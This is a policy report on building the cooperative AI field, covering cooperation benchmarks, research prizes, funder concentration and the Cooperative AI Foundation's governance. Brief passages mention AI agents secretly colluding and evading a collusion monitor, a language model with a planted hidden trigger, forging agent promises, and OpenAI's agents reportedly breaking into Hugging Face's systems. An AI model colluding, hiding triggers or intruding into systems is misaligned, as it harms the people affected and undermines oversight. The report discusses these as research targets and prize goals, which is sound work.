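A benchmark also stops being useful when every serious entry gets nearly full marks. Melting Pot's designers planned for this in 2021. Its test partners are trained agents, so researchers can make the test harder by replacing them with better ones as the technology improves. Concordia's organisers can similarly replace Gemma with a newer model while keeping the scenarios.

A main reason for having a benchmark was to compare results from different years, and replacing parts of the test makes this harder. Keeping a few of the old partners alongside the new ones would still allow some comparison. Replacing parts of the test also takes continuing work, which a grant for a single contest does not cover.

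Scoring the results reliably is a harder problem. Concordia uses a language model to turn the outcome of each story into a score. Hardt reports that models are biased judges and tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections can remove this bias using a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would. Scenarios with results that can be measured directly, such as a price or the number of workers on strike, avoid much of this difficulty, so a benchmark meant to last should probably contain more of them.

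### Does benchmarking narrow a field?

Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarks helped turn AI research into a monoculture, in which nearly everyone uses the same approach. Scientists value many things in a theory, such as simplicity, efficiency and being easy to explain, but a benchmark reduces these to one measure, usually accuracy. Once journals and conferences expect a record score, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the current best method. After 2012 that method was deep learning, and the surest way to improve it was to use a larger network and more data, which favoured companies that could afford both. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on rival methods did not grow.

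Much of the reply to Koch and Peterson comes from their own history. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and for the next 25 years machine learning was unusually diverse, with different families of methods leading at different times. The field narrowed when one family turned out to benefit far more than the others from fast chips and large datasets. Reviewers in the earlier period also asked for more than accuracy. One common graph showed how much data a method needed to reach a given score, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Strong benchmark results can also break up an orthodoxy, as those of the statistical speech program and the 2012 network did. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the monoculture has been extraordinarily productive.

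The objection is stronger for a young field, where researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure. If CAIF had made the Melting Pot score the standard in 2023, doctoral students might have spent years training agents to recognise teammates and exploit strangers. A contest is useful at this stage largely because it exposes such mistakes early, and the organisers of this one learned more from the winning agent's behaviour than from its score.

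Commercial interest could make matters worse. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI developers highlight serve more as flexible marketing stories than as standard measurements. A company selling AI negotiators would readily advertise a high score for "cooperative intelligence" without mentioning how the other side fared. A funder can reduce both dangers by supporting several benchmarks with different definitions of success and continuing to fund theory and other work that no benchmark can score. It should also ask for each agent's results to appear next to its partners' results, so that anyone who sees one quoted can easily find the other.

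### Cooperation benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still use Melting Pot, though often not in full. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026) uses a Melting Pot game about mining. A player can dig iron alone for 1 point, while gold pays 8 points each but only if two players mine the same piece within three steps of each other. The researchers tested their agents with the official unfamiliar partners, as the designers intended. They had to train on a smaller map because the original needed more memory than their graphics card had, and each stage of training took hundreds of millions of steps. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses four Melting Pot scenarios but leaves out the unfamiliar partners and adds all the players' rewards into one shared score, which removes the mixed motives. That is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but a reader who saw only the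 name Melting Pot could easily miss these changes.

Cost is therefore a barrier to using the test properly. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that researchers have rebuilt some of the scenarios to need much less computing, in work related to its small grant to Akbir Khan. Such rebuilding brings little prestige, but it may do more than a larger prize to get a benchmark widely used.

Concordia's code and scenarios for language models are public, so researchers can repeat the 2024 contest with newer models. CAIF has also given $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington for work that includes GovSim, in which agents share a limited resource and must avoid using it up. GovSim's results can be counted because the resource either lasts or runs out.

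None of these has the standing that ImageNet had in 2012. The testbeds sought in the June 2026 call will need maintenance funding for several years after the first paper, because someone must keep supplying partners that the agents have not encountered.

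## Prizes for finished work and prizes for reaching a goal

The NeurIPS contests offered small cash prizes to whoever ranked highest by a fixed date. Most scientific prizes have no such ranking. Recognition prizes go to finished work, and their sponsors mainly pay to draw attention to it. An inducement prize pays for reaching a goal, so its sponsor must know what result it wants but doesn't need to know who can achieve it or how.

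A young field can support a recognition prize once it produces enough good work each year for a jury to choose from, provided outsiders respect the jury. An inducement prize requires a goal that judges can check and that will still matter when somebody reaches it. It also requires entrants who can afford to work for months on the chance of being paid, as OscarD (2026) points out in *AI safety prizes*. Researchers who are still arguing about which questions matter will seldom agree on such a goal, so recognition prizes usually suit a field earlier than inducement prizes do.

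### What happens to a topic after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) is the largest study of recognition prizes. It covers 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and links each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines, or about four per award, so some topics count as prizewinning although the jury was probably honouring other work by the winner.

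Jin and colleagues matched each of these topics with five others in the same discipline that had won no prize. The two groups had grown almost identically on six measures in each of the ten years before the award. Jin and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the matched topics from the change in the prizewinning ones, as Campos and colleagues did for the cancelled political science meeting.

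Jin and colleagues used natural logarithms because topics differ greatly in size. In the decade after the award, the log of the yearly number of papers was 0.609 higher than before in the matched topics and 0.822 higher in the prizewinning ones. The difference in differences is 0.213, which means that prizewinning topics had on average about 24 per cent more papers than expected from their earlier growth (*e*^0.213 ≈ 1.24). This assumes that both groups would have continued to grow alike without the prize.

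The gap widened with time. In year *t* after the award it is

Δ*ₜ* = log(*Yₜ*) − log(*Ỹₜ*)

where *Yₜ* is the figure for the prizewinning topic and *Ỹₜ* the average for its matched topics. For papers, Δ was 0.3351 after ten years. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so the ratio is *e*^0.3351, or 1.398, which means 39.8 per cent more papers. If the matched topics produced 100 papers that year, the prizewinning topic produced about 140. Its output had grown roughly 3.4 per cent faster each year.

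| Measure | Log difference after ten years | Lead of prizewinning topics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 0.3351 | 39.8% |
| Citations per year | 0.2825 | 32.6% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 0.2232 | 25.0% |
| Scientists who continue to publish on the topic | 0.4366 | 54.8% |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 0.3129 | 36.7% |
| Star scientists, the most cited 5% of the discipline | 0.3878 | 47.4% |

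The figures for people matter most to a field-builder. Of the new entrants, 46 per cent were publishing their first paper on any subject, and the rest had moved from other topics. But these are averages, and only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics grew faster than their matched topics, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

More research money does not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2,853 prizewinning topics that had received NIH grants. These topics had no more NIH funding than the matched ones before the award, and their funding stayed flat afterwards, yet they still grew faster. The result held when every matched topic had NIH grants too. The test covers only NIH funding, so it cannot rule out new money from companies, charities or other governments.

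Growth was stronger after prizes that rewarded recent work, went almost entirely to one discipline or carried money. Recency mattered most. A prize for work one standard deviation more recent went with a 14.6 per cent larger gap in citations, compared with 5.3 per cent for a discipline-specific prize and 1.9 per cent for one with money. A sponsor who has to choose should therefore probably reward newer work rather than double the prize money.

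### Whether the prize causes the growth

Jin and colleagues call the relationship "non-causal" in their article. Uzzi was less careful in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, where he said they had found no evidence that money drives science and added, "Rather, it is a prize that has that effect."

Juries may simply be good at spotting topics that are about to grow. Suppose five topics each produce 200 papers a year. Ten years later, one produces 800 a year and the other four produce 400 each, regardless of which topics win prizes. Topics picked at random would average 480 papers a year. A jury that picks the fast-growing topic seven times in ten would average 680, or 42 per cent more, even if its prizes changed nothing. Comparing prizewinning topics with others that had grown at the same rate cannot remove this effect if jurors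 know about a new instrument, an unpublished result or a surge of student interest that has not yet affected the number of papers.

The timing gives some support to this explanation. The gap opened in the year after the award, but researchers who change topic because of a prize usually need longer than that to publish new work, so at least some of the early growth was probably already under way. The stronger growth after prizes for recent work fits both explanations, because a jury that rewards recent work is also more likely to pick a topic that is already growing.

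A funder also can't assume that a new prize would do as well as the ones in the sample, which were prominent enough to appear on Wikipedia's list of scientific prizes. Jin and colleagues adjusted for a prize's age and visibility when they compared different kinds of prize, but their main results are for established awards. The topics were also established, because the matching required ten years of earlier growth, and cooperative AI has had its name for less time than that.

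A prize could also draw a leading researcher away from a small field. Earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues found that prizewinners tend to move on to new topics, and that papers by comparable scientists who did not win receive fewer citations than expected. A large discipline can easily spare one scientist, but if a cooperative AI prize encouraged the head of one of the field's few laboratories to change topics, replacing them might take years.

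### English ploughs and modern puzzles

The best historical evidence on inducement prizes comes from farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows from 1839. A year before each show, the society announced which kinds of machine it would reward. Its engineers then tested the entries, for example by running reapers on a working farm. By 1939 inventors had entered 15,032 machines and the society had made 1,986 awards.

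Sponsors often put prizes where progress is already fast, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. From 1856 to 1872, the Royal Agricultural Society of England rotated its awards among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, regardless of what inventors were doing. During this period, a gold medal was associated with 12 to 16 per cent more patents in the relevant category, while doubling the prize money added less than 1 per cent. The cash covered about a third of the price of one winning machine, but winners could advertise the society's approval to farmers across the country.

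This is encouraging for a funder with more prestige than money, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the full century, and the result for the rotation years rests on only ten categories of machine. Some inventors may also have delayed their patents until their category's turn. Brunt and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a shift of effort from other inventions could not explain the increase, but in the published article (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas 2012) they wrote that it could explain part of it.

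A well-documented modern example is ARC Prize, a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles most people find easy. In 2024 the sponsors offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85 per cent of a hidden set. The organisers made the puzzles harder the following year, but first checked that people could solve them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no training.

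In 2025, 1,455 teams sent 15,154 entries to ARC Prize. The best entry solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents each, and nobody won the grand prize. The organisers also offered prizes for papers, and paper submissions rose from 47 to 90 in a year. They added five runners-up and eight honourable mentions because they thought so many of the papers were good. ARC Prize therefore got much published research without anyone reaching its goal, though nobody knows how much of that research the teams would have done anyway.

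Sponsors of inducement prizes often point out that entrants spend more than the purse. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent over $100 million pursuing a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, which one team won in 2004. This is a good deal for the sponsor, but the cost to society is the full amount, some of which paid for different teams to solve the same problems separately.

### Prizes in AI safety

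AI safety researchers began experimenting with prizes when their field was very small. The AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded, rewarded the best recent work in a series of short rounds. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that it received over 40 entries in the last two months of 2017, and they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. Entries then fell from about 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The four rounds paid out $60,000 by that page's own figures, although it gives the total as $50,000.

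The organisers closed the prize after the fourth round. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*, Slepnev blamed fading novelty and a lack of prestige, and doubted that anyone would do good safety research for a chance at $5,000. One reader had stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. Another said the prize had prompted an essay on a research agenda that would otherwise have appeared much later or not at all. Slepnev concluded that the money would do more good if it helped beginners, who need steady rewards rather than one contest with high stakes.

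The organisers had combined two aims that need different designs. A prize meant to honour the best work will mostly go to established researchers, and beginners will notice this. One reader suggested splitting the prize into a prestigious award and a separate fund that paid for any sufficiently good work by people without other support. The rounds also lasted only a few months, too short for anyone to plan a serious project around them.

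In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on a single theoretical problem, how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows even when people cannot check. Because nobody could yet test the proposals, the researchers published a list of imagined cases in which known methods would fail, and a proposal won if it survived all of them. *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. *Prizes for ELK proposals* had offered $50,000 for a really promising new idea, but no award reached that sum.

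Several entries contained ideas new to the judges, but most explored approaches the center had already considered. The contest was therefore an expensive way to buy new theory. But *Consider trying the ELK contest* explains that the contest's main purpose was to find people the center might hire, and a good proposal helps with that even if the judges have seen the idea before.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, was a contest to find important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling Prize* explains that the organisers could award one grand prize, five second prizes and ten third prizes. They received over 80 entries and gave out 11 third prizes, but awarded nothing higher. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, they had not found the kind of robust, major problem that would have justified a grand prize. The winning tasks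 became the 11 datasets in a research paper, *Inverse Scaling*. The contest found real weaknesses, though newer models later did well on some of the tasks.

Two later contests offered prizes for essays and for safety benchmarks. In 2023, Open Philanthropy received 135 essays in a contest meant to challenge its views on AI risk, though the organisers reported that the winners did not change the judges' opinions very much. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a finished forecasting project that it had not specifically funded, which was in effect a recognition prize. SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks, was open for 11 months, according to *$250K in Prizes*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and $250,000 for eight winners. Benchmarks suit a contest because judges can run them, but their value depends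 on whether other researchers adopt them.

None of these organisers had a comparison group, so they cannot say how much of the work would have happened without the prizes. Attracting entries was evidently the easier part of running a contest. The contests that asked for a definite product also left results beyond a list of winners.

### Designing a prize

The sponsor should write the goal first and check that even the easiest way of meeting it would produce something useful. Suppose a cooperative AI prize goes to the first monitor that catches 90 per cent of pairs of AI agents that are secretly colluding and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest pairs. In a market with 10,000 pairs, of which 10 collude, the monitor would flag 9 guilty pairs and about 100 innocent ones, or more than ten false alarms for every real case. A useful goal would require a much lower rate of false alarms and include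 tests on agents trained to evade the monitor.

The prize has to be large enough to justify entering, and the more rivals a team faces, the larger it must be. If 20 equally good teams compete for $100,000, each wins $5,000 on average, which might pay for two or three weeks of one researcher's time. A sponsor can raise the prize money, but it is cheaper to give the most promising teams small grants at the start and a prize at the end. Several prizes for partial progress also help, especially if winners must publish what they found, because rivals otherwise keep useful results to themselves until the deadline.

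Judging can cost more than the prizes. In 1878 an officer of the agricultural society put the cost of its trials at £2,000 a year, while its cash awards over the century averaged about £140 a show. Written proposals are cheaper to assess but harder to compare. The Alignment Research Center admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of its contest. It handled one conflict of interest clearly. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not take the money because he sat on the center's board. Cooperative AI is small enough that most possible jurors will have worked with a candidate, so the sponsor should settle conflict-of-interest rules before the first nomination.

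The agricultural society let inventors keep their patents and inspect one another's machines, so they could profit from their own designs and learn from others'. A charity building a field should normally ask winners to publish their methods and code under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, but it needs to make an exception for dangerous results. For example, a team that finds a reliable way for agents to collude unnoticed should be able to win without publishing the method, and the charity should state in the rules who may see it.

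Finally, the sponsor has to decide what happens if nobody wins. In 1877 the agricultural society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn. The judges withheld it because no entry was good enough, and a year later they gave it to an improved version of one of the rejected machines. This works if entrants know in advance that the offer will stay open. They should also know for how long, and what the sponsor will do with the money if nobody wins by then. Lowering the standard to avoid the embarrassment of having no winner would make the next prize less prestigious.

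### What cooperative AI could use now

The better choice for cooperative AI now is a yearly recognition prize for a paper from the previous two or three years, with a separate award for researchers at the start of their careers. Anyone should be able to nominate a paper, so that authors do not have to nominate themselves. Early-career researchers should have their own award because newcomers had to compete with established researchers for the AI Alignment Prize, and most of the newcomers soon stopped entering.

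A new prize has no prestige. A reader commenting on OscarD's post favours a "Nobel prize for ai safety", suggests a panel of trusted people, and expects prestige to matter more than money. CAIF could make its prize more prestigious by asking an established conference or learned society to give the award, and by choosing jurors whom economists and machine-learning researchers already respect. Prizes in a single discipline were associated with faster growth in Jin and colleagues' data, but cooperative AI draws on several disciplines. An award from a computer science conference would be the most useful to young researchers, because most of them will look for jobs in that field.

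Suppose the prize costs $50,000 a year including staff time, or $500,000 over ten years, and that the field would otherwise publish 200 papers a year. If the prize had a tenth of the effect in Jin and colleagues' figures, with the increase in papers rising steadily to 4 per cent in the tenth year, it would add about 44 papers over the decade, at roughly $11,000 each. That would be cheap compared with research grants. But if juries just pick topics that would have grown anyway, the prize would add no papers. CAIF could reasonably take this risk, but it should promise at least five years of awards, since few researchers would plan a career around a prize that might soon end.

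Large inducement prizes should wait until the testbeds from the June 2026 call exist and researchers trust them. Small ones could start sooner where a result is easy to check. OscarD describes a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger in a language model that the organisers had deliberately tampered with. CAIF could likewise pay for attacks on the systems AI agents use to prove their identity or make binding promises. If an attacker gets an agent to accept a forged promise, the judges can confirm the result by repeating the attack and pay the prize the same week.

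## Who pays, who decides, and what happens when the money stops

A young field's grants, fellowships and prizes may all depend on two or three funders. This makes decisions quick, and in its early years the field often has no other source of money. But research can shift towards the funders' concerns, critics may find no place in the field, and jobs can vanish when a funder changes its mind or loses its money.

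Funders can change what researchers study without giving orders. For example, a political scientist who wants to study how AI agents affect elections might see a call for proposals on threats between agents, apply to study threats instead, and train two students in that subject.

Funders can also unintentionally filter out their critics, because reviewers look for commitment and sceptics seldom show much. Suppose one in five interested students doubts the field's main assumptions, and selectors are half as likely to choose a doubter as anyone else for a fellowship, then a first grant, then a permanent job. Doubters would make up about 11 per cent of the fellows, 6 per cent of the grant recipients and 3 per cent of those given permanent jobs.

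Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to research on the long-term future, including AI safety, through the FTX Future Fund. His cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund dissolved. Grantees who had hired staff or turned down other jobs had to find new money quickly.

### One funder behind CAIF

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gets nearly all its money from Macroscopic Ventures. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records income of £2.37 million, of which £2.36 million came from grants. Macroscopic paid $3.0 million that year, one instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At the average exchange rate for 2024, that payment was worth about £2.35 million, nearly all of CAIF's grant income.

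The accounts do not give a start date for the four-year commitment. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows donations of £2.42 million in 2022 and £1.95 million in 2023, or roughly $3.0 million and $2.4 million. The $3.0 million for 2024 brings the total to $8.4 million, and a fourth payment of $3.0 million would bring it to exactly $11.4 million. The commitment therefore probably covered 2022 to 2025, in which case it has ended and CAIF is funded by reserves or a newer commitment. If the four years began in 2024, they run until the end of 2027.

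In 2021, Macroscopic's stated purpose was to support research on the quality of life of future generations. It has close ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR in 2013 and later co-founded Macroscopic. Jesse Clifton ran CLR and led its research on the causes of conflict before he became a grantmaker at Macroscopic.

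CAIF's priorities resemble this group's. It favours research on agents with different objectives, and it paid for a CLR project on spite. But Dafoe and colleagues had stressed mixed-motive settings in 2020, before CAIF existed. CAIF has also funded work on voting and humanitarian negotiations, which are fairly distant from CLR's main interests. The resemblance may be largely because Macroscopic backed people who already shared its concerns.

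The interests of CAIF's funder, Macroscopic, may be changing. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation worked with Macroscopic on a call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, that offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. According to the call, AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade. A funder who believes this has less reason to pay for five-year doctorates. One call does not show that Macroscopic is losing interest in CAIF, but CAIF should ask whether it is.

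### The board in 2021 and 2026

The trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) matter more than those of many charities because they make the final decision on every grant above £50,000, and the median grant is about three times that. The two executives decide the smaller ones. The table compares CAIF's prospective board of 2021 with the five trustees listed on the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page in 2026.

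| Employer | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The funder | Ruairi Donnelly | Jesse Clifton |
| An AI company | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel (both Google DeepMind) |
| Neither | Allan Dafoe (Centre for the Governance of AI), Gillian Hadfield (a university) | Gillian Hadfield (a university), Audrey Tang (Taiwan's cyber ambassador) |

In both 2021 and 2026, three of the Cooperative AI Foundation's five trustees worked for its funder, Macroscopic, or for an AI company. Macroscopic kept a seat because Clifton joined on 6 June 2025, the day Donnelly resigned. The company trustees in 2021 came from two rival firms, but the current two both work for Google DeepMind. In May 2025 the chair passed from Dafoe, who worked for an AI company, to Hadfield, who did not. The foundation's website still listed Horvitz as a trustee in May 2026, but the official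 register did not.

Company researchers bring expertise that few other people have. As the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) notes in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, Graepel co-wrote the two papers that launched the field and now leads a Google DeepMind team studying what happens after machines reach human-level intelligence. Trustees like him also know which results a company could use and whom to ask for access to its models. CAIF wants its research to influence real AI agents, and companies build most of those.

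The same trustees may find it hard to judge research that could embarrass their employers. If one proposal would help companies prove the identity of their agents, and an equally good one would test whether the leading companies' shopping agents collude to raise prices, a trustee who works for one of those leading companies could sincerely find the first more practical. There is no public evidence that any CAIF trustee has favoured an employer. The 2024 accounts report no transactions with trustees or bodies connected to them, but accounts would not show a biased choice between two good proposals.

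CAIF can get most of the benefits of involving company researchers without giving them a vote. Its seven advisers include Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, Natasha Jaques, who works there part-time, and Noam Brown of OpenAI. They can supply expertise and introductions without approving grants. Having one company researcher on the board is easy to defend, since someone should be able to tell the other trustees when a plan is technically naive, but having two from Google is harder to justify. If both stepped out of a decision involving Google, three trustees would remain, one of them an employee of CAIF's main funder.

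### Google as a partner

Google's influence on the June 2026 call extends beyond CAIF's board. Google DeepMind and Google.org backed the call. Schmidt Sciences manages it, and was founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. ARIA is the only backer without an obvious connection to Google.

There are good reasons to take the money. Google DeepMind can tell researchers which failures its agents produce, help make the testbeds realistic and adopt whatever works. A company that expects to profit from AI agents should arguably pay for research on their dangers. The call is also far larger than any CAIF could have offered alone.

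The call's test of philanthropic fit is hard to apply because Google DeepMind, which knows a great deal about which problems companies will solve themselves, also gains when charities pay for work it would otherwise have to fund. An outside panel should therefore apply the test, using the company's evidence but giving the company no vote. Grant agreements should let researchers publish unfavourable results without a sponsor's approval, and the partners could set aside part of the money for tests of their own products. Without such terms, nobody should treat the call as independent scrutiny of Google.

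### The criticism from Ahmed and colleagues

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine another field built with philanthropic money. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. Its main ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

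Ahmed and colleagues examine four ways the AI safety community forms its beliefs: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a reading group, enters AI safety through its forums, takes a job at a technology company and keeps reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Recruitment and research reinforce each other, because the people who persuaded the student to join also help decide which research looks important. Money from the FTX Future Fund strengthened the community, which kept most of its influence after the fund collapsed. In a later interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the host summarised Ahmed's view as that the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

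This descriptive evidence gives good reason to think the community exists, and it explains how newcomers enter it. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than academic economics, which also has a job market and shared assumptions. The evidence also doesn't show that the community's beliefs are wrong, since a belief that spreads through career advice may still be true.

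Some people sympathetic to AI safety accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Safety researcher Dan Braun (2026) complains in a series of forum posts, *Dan Braun's Shortform*, that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, publicly disagreed with Braun. He thought that research on the inner workings of neural networks, one of the field's most popular subjects, had probably harmed AI safety by taking people away from better work. The exchange shows that the community allows some public dissent, but both men agree that advanced AI is very dangerous and differ only about methods. Ahmed and colleagues are mainly concerned with assumptions that nobody inside the community questions.

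Funders can answer that they have also invited challenges to those assumptions. Open Philanthropy did so with its 2023 essay contest, but the winning essays hardly changed the judges' minds. The result alone doesn't show whether the judges were closed-minded or the essays were unconvincing. A funder would learn more by asking people outside the community to judge the essays as well.

The best reply to doubts about urgency is that events have supported it. CAIF now expects advanced agents much sooner than it did at its founding. The people who worried early about such agents were not simply frightening one another. They could still be wrong about which dangers matter most, and a shared culture makes such mistakes harder to notice.

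Cooperative AI is less exposed than AI safety as a whole, because many of its researchers came from game theory, economics and law and still publish in those fields. But CAIF recruits partly through MATS, which it paid £54,544 in 2024. A cheap safeguard would be one grant a year for an outside economist or sociologist to argue that CAIF's priorities are wrong. People unconnected to CAIF would choose the recipient.

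### More donors, but money from the same place

CAIF is unusual in AI safety because it has grown with little apparent help from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest private funder. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Its founders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

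Some important organisations depend heavily on Coefficient. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood relies on a $36 million Coefficient grant, more than twice CAIF's founding commitment. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

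Much more money is coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. AI safety will get only part of that, because the figure covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, and the company matches employees' gifts of stock. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

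Berger does not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant in this larger market, and he may well be right. But a dozen donors who all hold AI shares could stop giving in the same month. If a charity has *n* equal funders, each funder's giving varies by σ from year to year, and any two funders' gifts have a correlation of ρ, the charity's total income varies by

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

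If the charity has one funder whose giving varies by 40 per cent, its income also varies by 40 per cent. Four unrelated funders would reduce this to 20 per cent. If all four depend on AI share prices and the correlation between their giving is 0.8, the figure is 37 per cent, so the three extra funders add almost no security.

Nobody knows how likely a crash is. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the leading companies' values are to fall by 80 per cent within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent, but thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, are also heavily exposed to AI.

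An 80 per cent fall would reduce the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, still far more than cooperative AI could use. The greater danger is to organisations that hire in 2027 counting on gifts they have not yet received. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that AI safety money would matter much less after a crash, presumably because progress in AI would slow. Even if that is right, doctoral students could still lose their stipends.

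Some critics object to concentrated private giving even when it is steady. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) argue that very rich donors decide whether to serve the public interest and answer to almost nobody, although American taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar they give. Their employer, the Institute for Policy Studies, receives money from a private foundation, which shows how hard such funding is to avoid.

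Public funders answer to different people than philanthropies do. Britain's ARIA has nearly £50 million for Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents can coordinate securely. That is more than 25 times what CAIF spent in 2024. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the first recipients include a Cambridge team that hides identifying marks in robots' movements and researchers who want AI models to produce checkable proofs alongside their answers. ARIA awards new grants every quarter and makes results open-source by default.

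ARIA's money does not depend directly on the price of Anthropic shares, and Parliament can ask how the agency spends it. But ministers also change priorities, and a crash in AI shares could shrink tax revenues. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme focuses heavily on cryptography and software. The field needs both ARIA and CAIF, because a researcher studying what makes an agreement between AI agents fair might have a better chance of funding from CAIF.

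### Safeguards, and which ones CAIF uses

The table lists the usual protections for researchers and for the field. CAIF already has most of them in some form.

| Safeguard | Purpose | CAIF's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants need not guess at a funder's private wishes, and critics can check decisions against the rules | Yes, in the form of five questions for reviewers |
| Outside reviewers | People with other interests can spot good work that insiders overlook | Yes, as unpaid volunteers, though staff have made the final recommendations since 2025 |
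| Conflict rules | Nobody helps to decide on money for an employer, a friend or a former student | Yes, but advisers may receive grants |
| Multi-year commitments | Researchers can accept posts and students can finish their degrees | Partly, with grants of up to two years and longer support for PhD fellows |
| Co-funding | A project survives one funder's change of mind | Yes, in the June 2026 call |
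| Planned exit | Grantees have time to find other support | None known |

The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page shows that CAIF has policies on trustees' conflicts of interest and on conflicting interests generally. CAIF could easily strengthen these policies by naming, with each list of grants, the trustees and reviewers who stepped aside, so that outsiders could see whether the policies are ever applied.

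Co-funding protects a project only when the funders' money comes from separate sources. FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, appeared to have two funders, CAIF and Macroscopic, but Macroscopic could have ended the funding from both by changing its priorities.

CAIF wants more funders. Its job notice for a first chief executive listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties, a task that now falls to Goebelbecker. If Macroscopic continues to give about $3 million a year, Goebelbecker will need to raise another $3 million a year from other donors to bring Macroscopic's share down to half. The joint call alone does not diversify CAIF's funding, because partners who pay for research projects do not necessarily pay for CAIF's staor fellows. Public science agencies and companies outside AI would add more security than another donor with AI shares. CAIF is also not registered for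 Gift Aid, the British scheme that adds 25 pence to each pound a taxpayer donates, so it would have to register before appealing to small donors in Britain.

### Planning the end

At the end of 2024 CAIF had £2.72 million in reserve, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. It kept the money in cash and earned no interest. At 4 per cent interest, its total cash of nearly £4 million would have earned around £150,000, the size of a median research grant.

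CAIF's formal minimum reserve is much lower: it aims to hold at least three months' operating costs, about £150,000. This does not cover its promises to researchers. CAIF gave eight of its first 16 PhD fellows full funding and said it would renew their support until they finished. At up to $40,000 each, their living costs could reach $320,000 a year, or roughly £250,000. The minimum reserve would cover those costs for about seven months if CAIF paid nobody else.

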